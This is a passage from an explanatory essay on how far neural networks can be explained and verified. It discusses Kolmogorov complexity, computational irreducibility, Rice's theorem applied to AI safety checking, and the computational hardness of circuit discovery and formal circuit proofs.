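How much of a capable system's knowledge is patternless is an empirical question, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, although 255,168 different games are possible, whereas nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They expect systems that do many human tasks to be even harder to compress. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and even their knowledge of balloons includes facts that no principle would predict, such as that clowns often hold them.

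Some long explanations are still short enough to read in full. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, it would take 14 years to read the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. But Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know somewhat more than a megabyte about their own language, and reading a megabyte would take only about 17 hours. Remembering a megabyte, which is 8 million bits, would be much harder, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

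A system that takes a long time to describe can still be easy to understand. The numbers in a telephone directory follow no useful pattern, but people understand the directory because a short rule describes how it is arranged and each entry can be read on its own. Lillicrap and Kording similarly divide knowledge of brains and networks into compact principles and incompressible data. A trained network that stored its facts as separately as a directory does could contain a lot of incompressible data and still be fairly easy to understand. A network is harder to understand when its facts are both numerous and entangled.

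### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that the valuable abilities of large language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that if someone could explain a model completely, the explanation would be a set of human-readable rules describing what the model does on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

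The failure of expert systems shows only that the rules engineers wrote down were not good enough, not that no rules would be. If the rules can be any length, the model itself is a set of readable rules, since each of its steps is simple arithmetic on known numbers. If the rules have to be short, the argument needs a proof that no short set would work, and the failure of expert systems doesn't provide one. It is still some evidence that short rules for general language ability are very hard to write, and perhaps that none exist.

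The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. Even if no set of rules captured everything a model does, the part left out need not be the valuable part. A model's quirks and mistakes may be as hard to describe as its skills. For example, the one-switch rule for the staircase network misses a single case in which the light stays off, which most tenants would consider a fault.

Besides the historical argument, Cheng argues more generally that rules are discrete, whereas a skill involves continuous quantities that all depend on one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut, each of which depends on the others. But quantities that depend on one another can have a short, exact description. Every planet pulls continuously on every other,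 and Newton's law of gravitation describes the pull in one line, although working out where the planets will be takes effort. A language model on a digital computer is also not continuous, because its weights and activations have a limited number of digits.

Cheng also argues that models could not explain themselves because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and computer-checkable rules cannot prove some true statements. It does not prevent a system from containing its own description. For example, programmers can write short programs that print their own code.

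Cheng thinks interpretability research can narrow the most dangerous blind spots and build local understanding of causes. Cheng argues only against the hope of complete explanation, and on that point the argument adds little to the theorems.

### Short recipes for opaque systems

Kolmogorov complexity can be low even for a large, capable network, and this limitation affects all of these arguments. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play games by playing against itself, without studying human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any person.

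Suppose the rules and training code for such a system take up 400,000 bits, and a 64-bit random seed determines every chance event in training. If the run is exactly repeatable, these 400,064 bits produce the trained network, so its complexity is at most about 400,064 bits, even if its weights fill 800 million bits. The training program with its seed is a short and completely faithful description of the network, so neither the Complexity Gap Theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's inequality rules out such a description.

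The training code would hardly help someone who wants to know why the network chose a particular move. To predict a move from the code, they would have to repeat the whole training and then run the trained network. Kolmogorov complexity ignores this running time, but a related measure called logical depth takes it into account. Reading the code also would not reveal which concepts the network had formed, some of which people may not have.

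Perfect play at Go has an even shorter description: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, and choose a move that does best against the best replies. This description is exact, but nobody could ever carry it out. When Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, they must mean a way that someone could use. A short description is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a system as a whole.

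Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, producing shapes that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules and the starting grid to predict what happens. An observer who cannot simulate every cell has to learn the kinds of shape and how each behaves, which takes longer to describe than the rules.

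## When behaviour can be learned only by running the system

A system with simple rules can behave in ways that nobody knows how to predict without running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding out what it does after many steps takes about as much computation as carrying out those steps.

### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change together by one fixed rule. Each cell is 1 or 0, and the three nearest cells in the row above determine its value. The new cell is 1 if either the upper-left cell is 1 or at least one of the other two is 1, but not both. The table starts with a single 1 and shows the next four rows.

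| Row | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | Centre | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any visible pattern. Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it does not become periodic in the first billion steps. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether anyone can compute the nth cell with less than about n steps of work. Wolfram had no proof that this is impossible, so the irreducibility of even his best-known example is a conjecture.

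Other parts of the pattern are easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, the first three cells from the left edge are always 1, 1, 0, and the fourth is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows. We can therefore tell that the fourth cell of row one million is 0 without computing the rows before it. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* describes more such regularities, including diagonals on the left that eventually repeat. Wolfram calls these pockets of computational reducibility, and thinks every irreducible system contains some.

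Even if a neural network is irreducible, anyone who can run it can find out how it responds to one prompt. Irreducibility matters more when a run is slow or dangerous, or when someone needs to know how the network responds to every possible prompt.

### Training by random changes

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied whether training produces irreducible systems. Instead of a neural network, he used a "rule array", a grid in which each cell computes its value from two or three cells in the row above, using one of two simple rules. For example, one rule might give 1 when both inputs are 1, and the other might give 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each training step changes the rule at one randomly chosen position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

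This crude method worked on several tasks. In one, the array had to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 30 steps, and a typical run needed 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. In another, after 50,000 changes, an array closely approximated a numerical function with sudden jumps. Arrays also learned yes-or-no functions of three inputs. The trained arrays usually looked random, and different runs gave different solutions. Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in them and concluded that training finds complicated behaviour that happens to meet the goal.

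He goes further and argues that a system people can understand has to be computationally reducible, so forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the full power of computation. He thinks its recent successes would have been unlikely under that constraint. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy, takes this as a reason to expect a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it, and warns against regulations that demand perfect explainability.

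The experiments are good evidence that training often misses a readable solution, but much weaker evidence for the claim about power. For a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps, Wolfram built a simple solution by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place. Random changes usually did not find this solution, but it worked just as well. In a similar task, a different training method, which tries every possible single change and makes the best one, found a solution that he calls very "mechanical", although it got stuck on the numerical function. For functions of three inputs, the arrays he designed to be readable were considerably larger than the trained ones, but they could still compute the functions.

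Wolfram also infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the arrays look. He writes that we can "expect" the processes to be irreducible but offers no proof. Real networks sometimes learn a mechanism that people can describe, as those trained on modular addition did.

### Short to describe, long to compute

In the 1980s Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called *logical depth*. It is the time that the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, needs to produce it, as distinct from the program's length. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is a chosen allowance. The allowance matters because a slightly longer program may be much faster.

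A million repetitions of "01" are shallow, since a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are almost certainly shallow too, because the shortest program is little more than an instruction to print a copy of them. A very short program also produces the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column, but if there is no shortcut, it has to run for a long time, which would make the column deep. A trained network may be deep too, because its training code is a short but slow way to produce its weights. It is deep only if no equally short program can produce them much faster, and nobody has shown this for the networks people train.

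Chess endgame tables show what this can mean for understanding. An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. A computer builds it backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
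4. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes, and the positions left over are draws.

The table follows entirely from the rules of chess, and the program that builds it is short. Yet with seven pieces on the board, counting the kings, some forced wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players can replay such a win and check any step in the table, so they know for certain that the moves win. But for most of the moves they cannot give the kind of reason they give in ordinary games, such as that a move traps the king or protects a pawn.

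The winning moves in chess endgame tables may still have reasons that people could understand. Beginners learn a simple method for winning with a king and rook against a lone king, and experts have used tables to work out advice for some harder endings. Nobody has proved that the longest wins have no useful explanation. The tables are still a clear case of verification without understanding, but the verification was possible only because a computer could list every position.

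### No program can check every program

No such exhaustive method exists for programs in general. The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "it stops", D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so H cannot exist.

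Now suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it never produces output X. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program N that does two things:

1. It ignores its own input and runs M on w without printing anything.
2. If M stops, it prints X.

N prints X if M stops on w, and never prints X otherwise. We could therefore use the checker on N to determine whether M stops on w, for any M and w. Turing showed that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

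Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on a program's input-output behaviour. If a silent, never-ending program has the property, as it does here, the second step becomes "behave like some program that lacks the property". If it lacks the property, N instead imitates a program that has it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to AI on the ground that safety depends on what a system does, not on how its code is written. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states, and these are easy to check.

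Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always finishes and is right about every program, but it does not rule out checking a particular program. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, show both points for the study of brains and networks. They count a system as reverse-engineered only if someone can supply a compact program that finds the smallest set of changes needed to give the system some desired behaviour. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no general method can do this for every system. They then reverse-engineer several small systems in this sense, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

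### Models with limits on input and running time

The proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that may run forever. A deployed language model has a limit on the length of its input and on how long it runs, so every run ends. In principle, one can decide whether it ever produces X by trying every input, as the inspector could with the eight inputs of the staircase network. (If the model makes random choices, the check has to cover those as well.)

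Checking every input is impossible in practice. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A machine that tried a billion a second would need more than 10^4983 years to try them all. For a deployed model, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation that exhaustive checking requires. A cleverer method might avoid that computation for a particular model, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to think such a method is impossible.

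Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem remains even when systems are finite, contrary to a view the paper attributes to Melo and colleagues. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no procedure can list all the statements of a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure. Giving guarantees that cover finite systems of every size would therefore still be impossible. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, which is the case that matters when checking a particular model before release.

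The paper also argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. This result too rules out only a method that works for all systems. Developers could still check each new version separately, or allow only changes that they can prove harmless, which would limit how the system develops.

### A verifier that people trust

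Developers may want an AI system to do the checking for them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, prove a limit on such systems. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". The paper connects this with safety, because a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.
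- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether or not they have good grounds.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that if a system is accurate and some group of people trusts it, it cannot reason at human level. In particular, it fails at program verification, planning and graph reachability.

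In program verification, an AI system A must say whether a program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program Q that takes as input another program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always stops, Q runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise Q just stops. If A is accurate, Q always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified P. But A can never certify Q. If it did, Q could be run on its own text and the record of that certification, and it would have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible.

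People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that the special program always stops, which A can never certify. They can do this only because they assume A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, they have proved nothing. Developers could build a new system that certifies the old special program, but the same construction would then produce another program that the new system cannot certify.

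Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Unlike Rice's theorem, the theorem applies to finite problems such as this one. For any size T and any accurate, trusted system that makes no random choices, there is a graph of size T on which the system answers "don't know" if it runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant. Yet a short proof, whose length does not grow with T, shows that this graph has no path between the two points.

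The graph represents the steps of a program that runs A to check whether the program will still be running after T steps. If A outputs yes, the program stops immediately. Otherwise, it runs forever. Any output from A well before step T would therefore be false. If T is a billion, A would need almost a billion steps to determine something that a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always stops and never enters such a state itself. They acknowledge that these results concern the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The programs A fails on are easy for people to understand. A fails on them because they run A on their own code, which has little to do with why trained networks are opaque.

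### Predictable averages and built-in guarantees

A system's averages can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. Nobody can track every molecule of air in a room, but the air's pressure follows a simple law. Similarly, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in Rule 30's centre column are 1s, so "about half" is a good forecast for a long stretch, though nobody has proved that the proportion approaches exactly half. Wolfram accepts that large machine learning systems have regularities of this kind, such as smooth training curves. He is less sure that people will learn anything from them about how a system processes information.

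Averages can help show that a model meets a specification such as "fewer than 1 per cent of answers contain an error". They do little to show that the model never produces output X, because a single exception would refute that claim.

Developers can sometimes make the second kind of claim true by design. If a filter checks everything a model writes and blocks X, the combined system never produces X, however irreducible the model is. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, which is about checking all programs, including those not designed to be verified. The filter is easy to verify because X is one exact string, but nobody has an equally simple test for dangerous advice.

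## When an explanation exists but the search for it is too costly

A network's behaviour may have a good explanation that would take too long to find. Suppose ten of a network's 1,000 neurons are enough to produce some behaviour, and a researcher wants to know which ten. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need over eight million years to test them all, although it could confirm the right set almost instantly if given it.

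A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. There are an enormous number of ways to connect 1,000 towns by cable, but the one that uses the least cable can be found simply by repeatedly adding the shortest link between two towns that aren't yet connected, directly or through other towns. Whether the search for circuits has a similar shortcut is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, whatever method is used.

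### Easy to check, hard to find

In complexity theory, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows as the square, for example, a problem twice as large takes four times as long. A method whose time doubles with every extra neuron is not fast, because adding ten neurons makes it take about a thousand times as long.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check quickly. Very large sudoku puzzles are an example, since filling in the grid can take extremely long but checking a full grid is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.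 This is unproven, so the hardness results below all depend on this conjecture or similar ones.

Some problems seem to be harder still. Suppose the researcher wants ten neurons that reproduce the network's output on every possible input. Even if someone gives her the right ten, there are usually far too many inputs to test them all. Problems of this form, where a solution must pass a test in every case, belong to a class called Σ2 (sigma-two), and the hardest of them are Σ2-complete. Theorists widely believe that Σ2-complete problems are strictly harder than NP-complete ones, although a fast method for NP-complete problems would also lead to a fast method for Σ2-complete problems.

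### Sufficient, necessary and patched circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply this theory to multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks to which the staircase network belongs. Transformers contain layers of this kind, so the results also bear on the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models. The staircase network can illustrate three of their definitions:

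- A sufficient circuit gives the network's output after someone removes all the other neurons. With one switch up and the maintenance signal off, h1 is sufficient on its own, because h1 = 1 and the light is 1.
- A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so removing the set disables them all. For the same input, h1 is also a necessary circuit.
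- A patched circuit is a set of neurons whose activations, copied from a run on one input into runs on other inputs, make the network give the first input's output. With both switches down the light is 0, but copying h1 = 1 from the one-switch run changes it to 1.

Each definition has a local version, which covers only some given inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input. The difference can be large even in a tiny network. Unit h1 alone is sufficient when one switch is up, but with both switches up and the signal off, it gives 2 instead of 0. Only the circuit with all three units is sufficient for all eight inputs.

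The table shows how hard it is to find these kinds of circuits with at most a chosen number of neurons. It also includes two related problems.

| What to find | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Patched circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard, and in Σ2 |
| Neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, and in Σ2 |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, and in Σ2 | NP-hard, and in Σ2 |
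| Neurons active on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast | Not known |

The last problem is easy because a computer can run the network on both sets of inputs and compare each neuron's activations. Finding a neuron that responds to a concept therefore takes much less computation than finding the smallest circuit that uses that concept.

The proof for sufficient circuits on one input turns an NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether a large group contains, say, four people who all know one another, given a list of who knows whom. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are active, and the output is 1 only if at least six pair neurons are active.

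In a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons, two are the input and output neurons and at least six represent pairs, leaving at most four for people. Four people form only six pairs, so all four must know each other. A fast method for finding the circuit would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and the same construction works for groups of any size.

### Shallow networks and approximate answers

The network in this proof has only four layers, no matter how large the group is, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also prove a stronger result about how the computation required grows with the size of the network.

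Some NP-complete problems become manageable when one quantity is small. For example, suppose a museum wants to place k guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A known method takes about 2^k steps for each unit of the museum's size, so with ten guards, a museum twice as large takes only twice as long. Trying every set of ten neurons is much worse, because going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons multiplies the work by about a thousand. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no method can match the good behaviour of the museum method, even when the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the sizes of the weights and the size of the circuit are all small. (This proof relies on a second conjecture that researchers widely accept.)

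Searching for circuits takes little computation if the whole network is small. The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo has 16 units and therefore 65,536 possible sets of units, which a computer could easily test. The network is still unexplained, because knowing which units matter does not show how they work together. The computation needed to search for circuits is therefore a separate obstacle from the one that stopped ARC's researchers.

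Even finding a circuit a little larger than the smallest one can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the hard problems above are "inapproximable" in five senses. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the best size, and no family of fast methods can get as close to the best size, in percentage terms, as the user chooses. The other three results rule out methods that are fast and wrong in only a few cases, fast and very probably right in every case, or always right and very probably fast.

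These results rule out a method that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest circuit size, but they don't by themselves rule out one whose sufficient circuits are never more than, for example, twice that size. The approximation is also only in the circuit's size, and the circuit must still reproduce the network's output exactly. Allowing small errors in the output might make the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues leave that question for future work.

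### Quasi-minimal circuits

A weaker request can make the search easy. A quasi-minimal circuit gives the right output on the chosen input and comes with one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes that output. The rest of the circuit may include neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues find one as follows:

1. Put the neurons in any order, and imagine removing them one after another until none is left.
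2. The full network gives the right output, and the empty network does not.
3. Test the network halfway between these two. If it gives the right output, continue with the half of the sequence after it, and otherwise with the half before it.
4. Repeat until a working network is next to a failing one. The working network is the circuit, and the neuron that separates the two is the breaking point.

With 1,000 neurons, this method takes about ten tests instead of 2.6 × 10^23. It always finds an answer because the sequence begins with a success and ends with a failure, so somewhere a success must be followed by a failure. But the circuit can be far too large. If the first neuron in the order is essential, the method may return the whole network. A better order, such as one based on the weights, can lead to smaller circuits but does not guarantee them.

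Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain why circuit-finding tools often look successful and then disappoint. Their example is an automated tool, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, that tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour. Because the tool is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These share some properties with ideal circuits, such as a neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, but they can also contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs, as researchers have observed in practice.

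The account is plausible, but complexity only partly explains failures on new inputs. However long a tool runs, it cannot detect failures on inputs it never tests. For example, the inspector who tested the staircase light only with the maintenance signal off could not see how the light behaved with the signal on. The obvious remedy is to search for the smallest circuit that works on every input, but according to the theory, this is even harder than the original search.

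### Trees, linear models and ensembles

Engineers often consider simpler kinds of model easier to interpret than neural networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests this belief by comparing how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision in terms of the input, not the model's internal parts. Answering these questions can mean finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, or the smallest set of facts about the input that settles it. For example, a journal's system might reject any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point, so those two facts would be enough to settle its decision.

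They compared neural networks with two simpler kinds of model: decision trees, which reach a decision through a sequence of questions, and linear models, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network | Ensemble of trees or of linear models |
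|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses it | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts settle it | Fast | Fast | As hard as NP-complete | As hard as NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ2-complete | Σ2-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts lead to "yes" | Fast | Hard to count | Hard to count | Hard to count |

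Linear models are easy to explain because each input contributes separately to the score. Suppose an applicant has 40 points and needs 60, and changing three answers would add 15, 10 and 5 points. Ranking the changes by points shows that the first two are enough and that no single change is. Changes to a network's inputs can't be ranked this way, since the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. Even the counting problem is easier for linear models. An exact count is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and a good approximation is always fast. Barceló and colleagues show that networks have neither advantage, again assuming standard conjectures.

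Neither trees nor linear models are easier on every question. Ensembles are as hard as neural networks on all four questions, and Bassan and colleagues find that this holds even when every model in the ensemble is tiny. Using only a few trees makes several kinds of explanation fast to compute, but explanations are already hard to compute for an ensemble of just two linear models.

Combining two models that are easy to analyze can produce one that is hard to analyze. Suppose a system gives applicants points for their answers and approves them only if two models both output yes. The first outputs yes for totals of at least 5,000,000 points and the second for totals of at most 5,000,000, so the system approves only applicants with exactly 5,000,000 points. Deciding whether any combination of answers adds up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete but hard only when the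 numbers have many digits.

Barceló and colleagues also find an advantage for shallow networks. They sort hard problems into finer grades and show, for example, that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. This result assumes that the weights have few digits and that a further conjecture holds. It is compatible with the results on circuits because the two concern different questions, and because the problem is still NP-complete for networks with only a few layers.

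All these comparisons measure a computer's work, not a person's understanding. A computer can quickly answer most of the table's questions about a decision tree with a million branches, but nobody could understand the whole tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

### Whether the worst case matters

The main objection to these results is that they describe the worst case. NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network. The proofs use networks that encode puzzles, and training might never produce such networks. People often solve NP-complete problems in practice. One such problem is deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values meets a long list of conditions, and programs called SAT solvers settle many large practical cases of it. Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is also NP-hard in general,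 yet training works because good weights are enough.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume that it helps. Worst-case analysis shows which problems researchers can solve without that assumption. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have a helpful structure, such as many circuits that do the same job, which would make one easy to find. But they argue that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing tools often return circuits that are unfaithful or conflict with one another.

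This evidence is fairly weak, because tools can fail from being crude, and their failures do not show that a better tool would fail too. The theorems do not establish a minimum difficulty for the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues also note that a computer can translate any NP-complete problem into one for a SAT solver. This could help researchers find sufficient and patched circuits for given inputs, but they cannot expect an efficient translation of the Σ2-complete problem.

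### Circuits that come with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits that provably match a network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Their method joins the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds.

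They compared this with the same search using a finite sample of inputs instead of a proof. The networks were vision models from earlier verification research, including a yearly competition for verification programs. They are far smaller than today's large language models. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others.

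| Images | Average circuit size: sampled, proved | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Average time: sampled, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16, 19 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds, 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 13, 16 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 29, 30 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds, 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 6, 7 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes |

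All the proved circuits matched throughout the region because the search accepted only circuits that did. The more informative result is that this took only a few extra components. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere very close to inputs on which they had worked. But a single mismatch counts as a failure, so a circuit that failed may still have been right nearly everywhere in the region.

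In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the input fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any activations that inputs from a region could produce. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits from two standard methods passed this test. For the photographs, finding circuits with a proof took as long as 90 minutes on average.

They also distinguish four grades of minimality, using the example of a system with six parts and two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. Part 1 copies y, and parts 2 and 3 copy x. Parts 4 and 5 are 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and part 6 is always 0. The system outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are 1, so its output always equals y.

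| Grade | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Removing parts one at a time can stop with parts 1, 2 and 3 left, even if part 1 alone would work, because it never tries removing 2 and 3 together. This cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees have this property, so removing parts one at a time reaches a subset-minimal circuit.

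One way to find the smallest circuit is to identify groups of parts such that every working circuit contains at least one part from each group, then compute the smallest set with a member in every group. The second step is NP-complete, but existing solvers often complete it quickly. Even when the groups are limited to three parts each, no working circuit can be smaller than the resulting set. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. This supports the objection about worst cases, at least for these networks.

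The proofs cover only small changes to chosen images, and they depend on verification programs that cannot yet handle the largest models. They also establish only that a circuit matches the network, so a researcher with a proved circuit of 19 filters still has to work out what those filters compute.

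## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation that can be checked

Some networks might behave in striking ways for no reason, in which case no search would find an explanation. ARC, the group behind AlgZoo, is betting that such behaviour always has a reason, based on a long-standing way of thinking in mathematics.

### Coincidences in mathematics

Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians are confident that it does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this confidence with a *no-coincidence principle*, the principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

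The reason does not have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives an example about prime numbers. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this is so, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

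Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute because it does not define "outrageous" or "reason". ARC's conjecture gives both words an exact meaning for one kind of computation.

### ARC's conjecture

A reversible circuit is a set of logic gates that never turns two different inputs into the same output. ARC considers reversible circuits with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Such a circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, which receives a circuit together with a string of bits called the advice, and behaves as follows:

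- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice that makes the verifier accept. The length of this advice is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

The advice plays the part of the explanation, and property P is the outrageous coincidence. Suppose n is 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 counterexamples to P. The chance of having none is

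(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1024

or about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. Anyone who looks at the gates can see this, and the conjecture is that every circuit with P has some such structure, which short advice can describe. (The calculation above treats a random circuit as a perfect shuffle. For large n, real random circuits have a better chance of satisfying P, because there are far fewer circuits than shuffles.)

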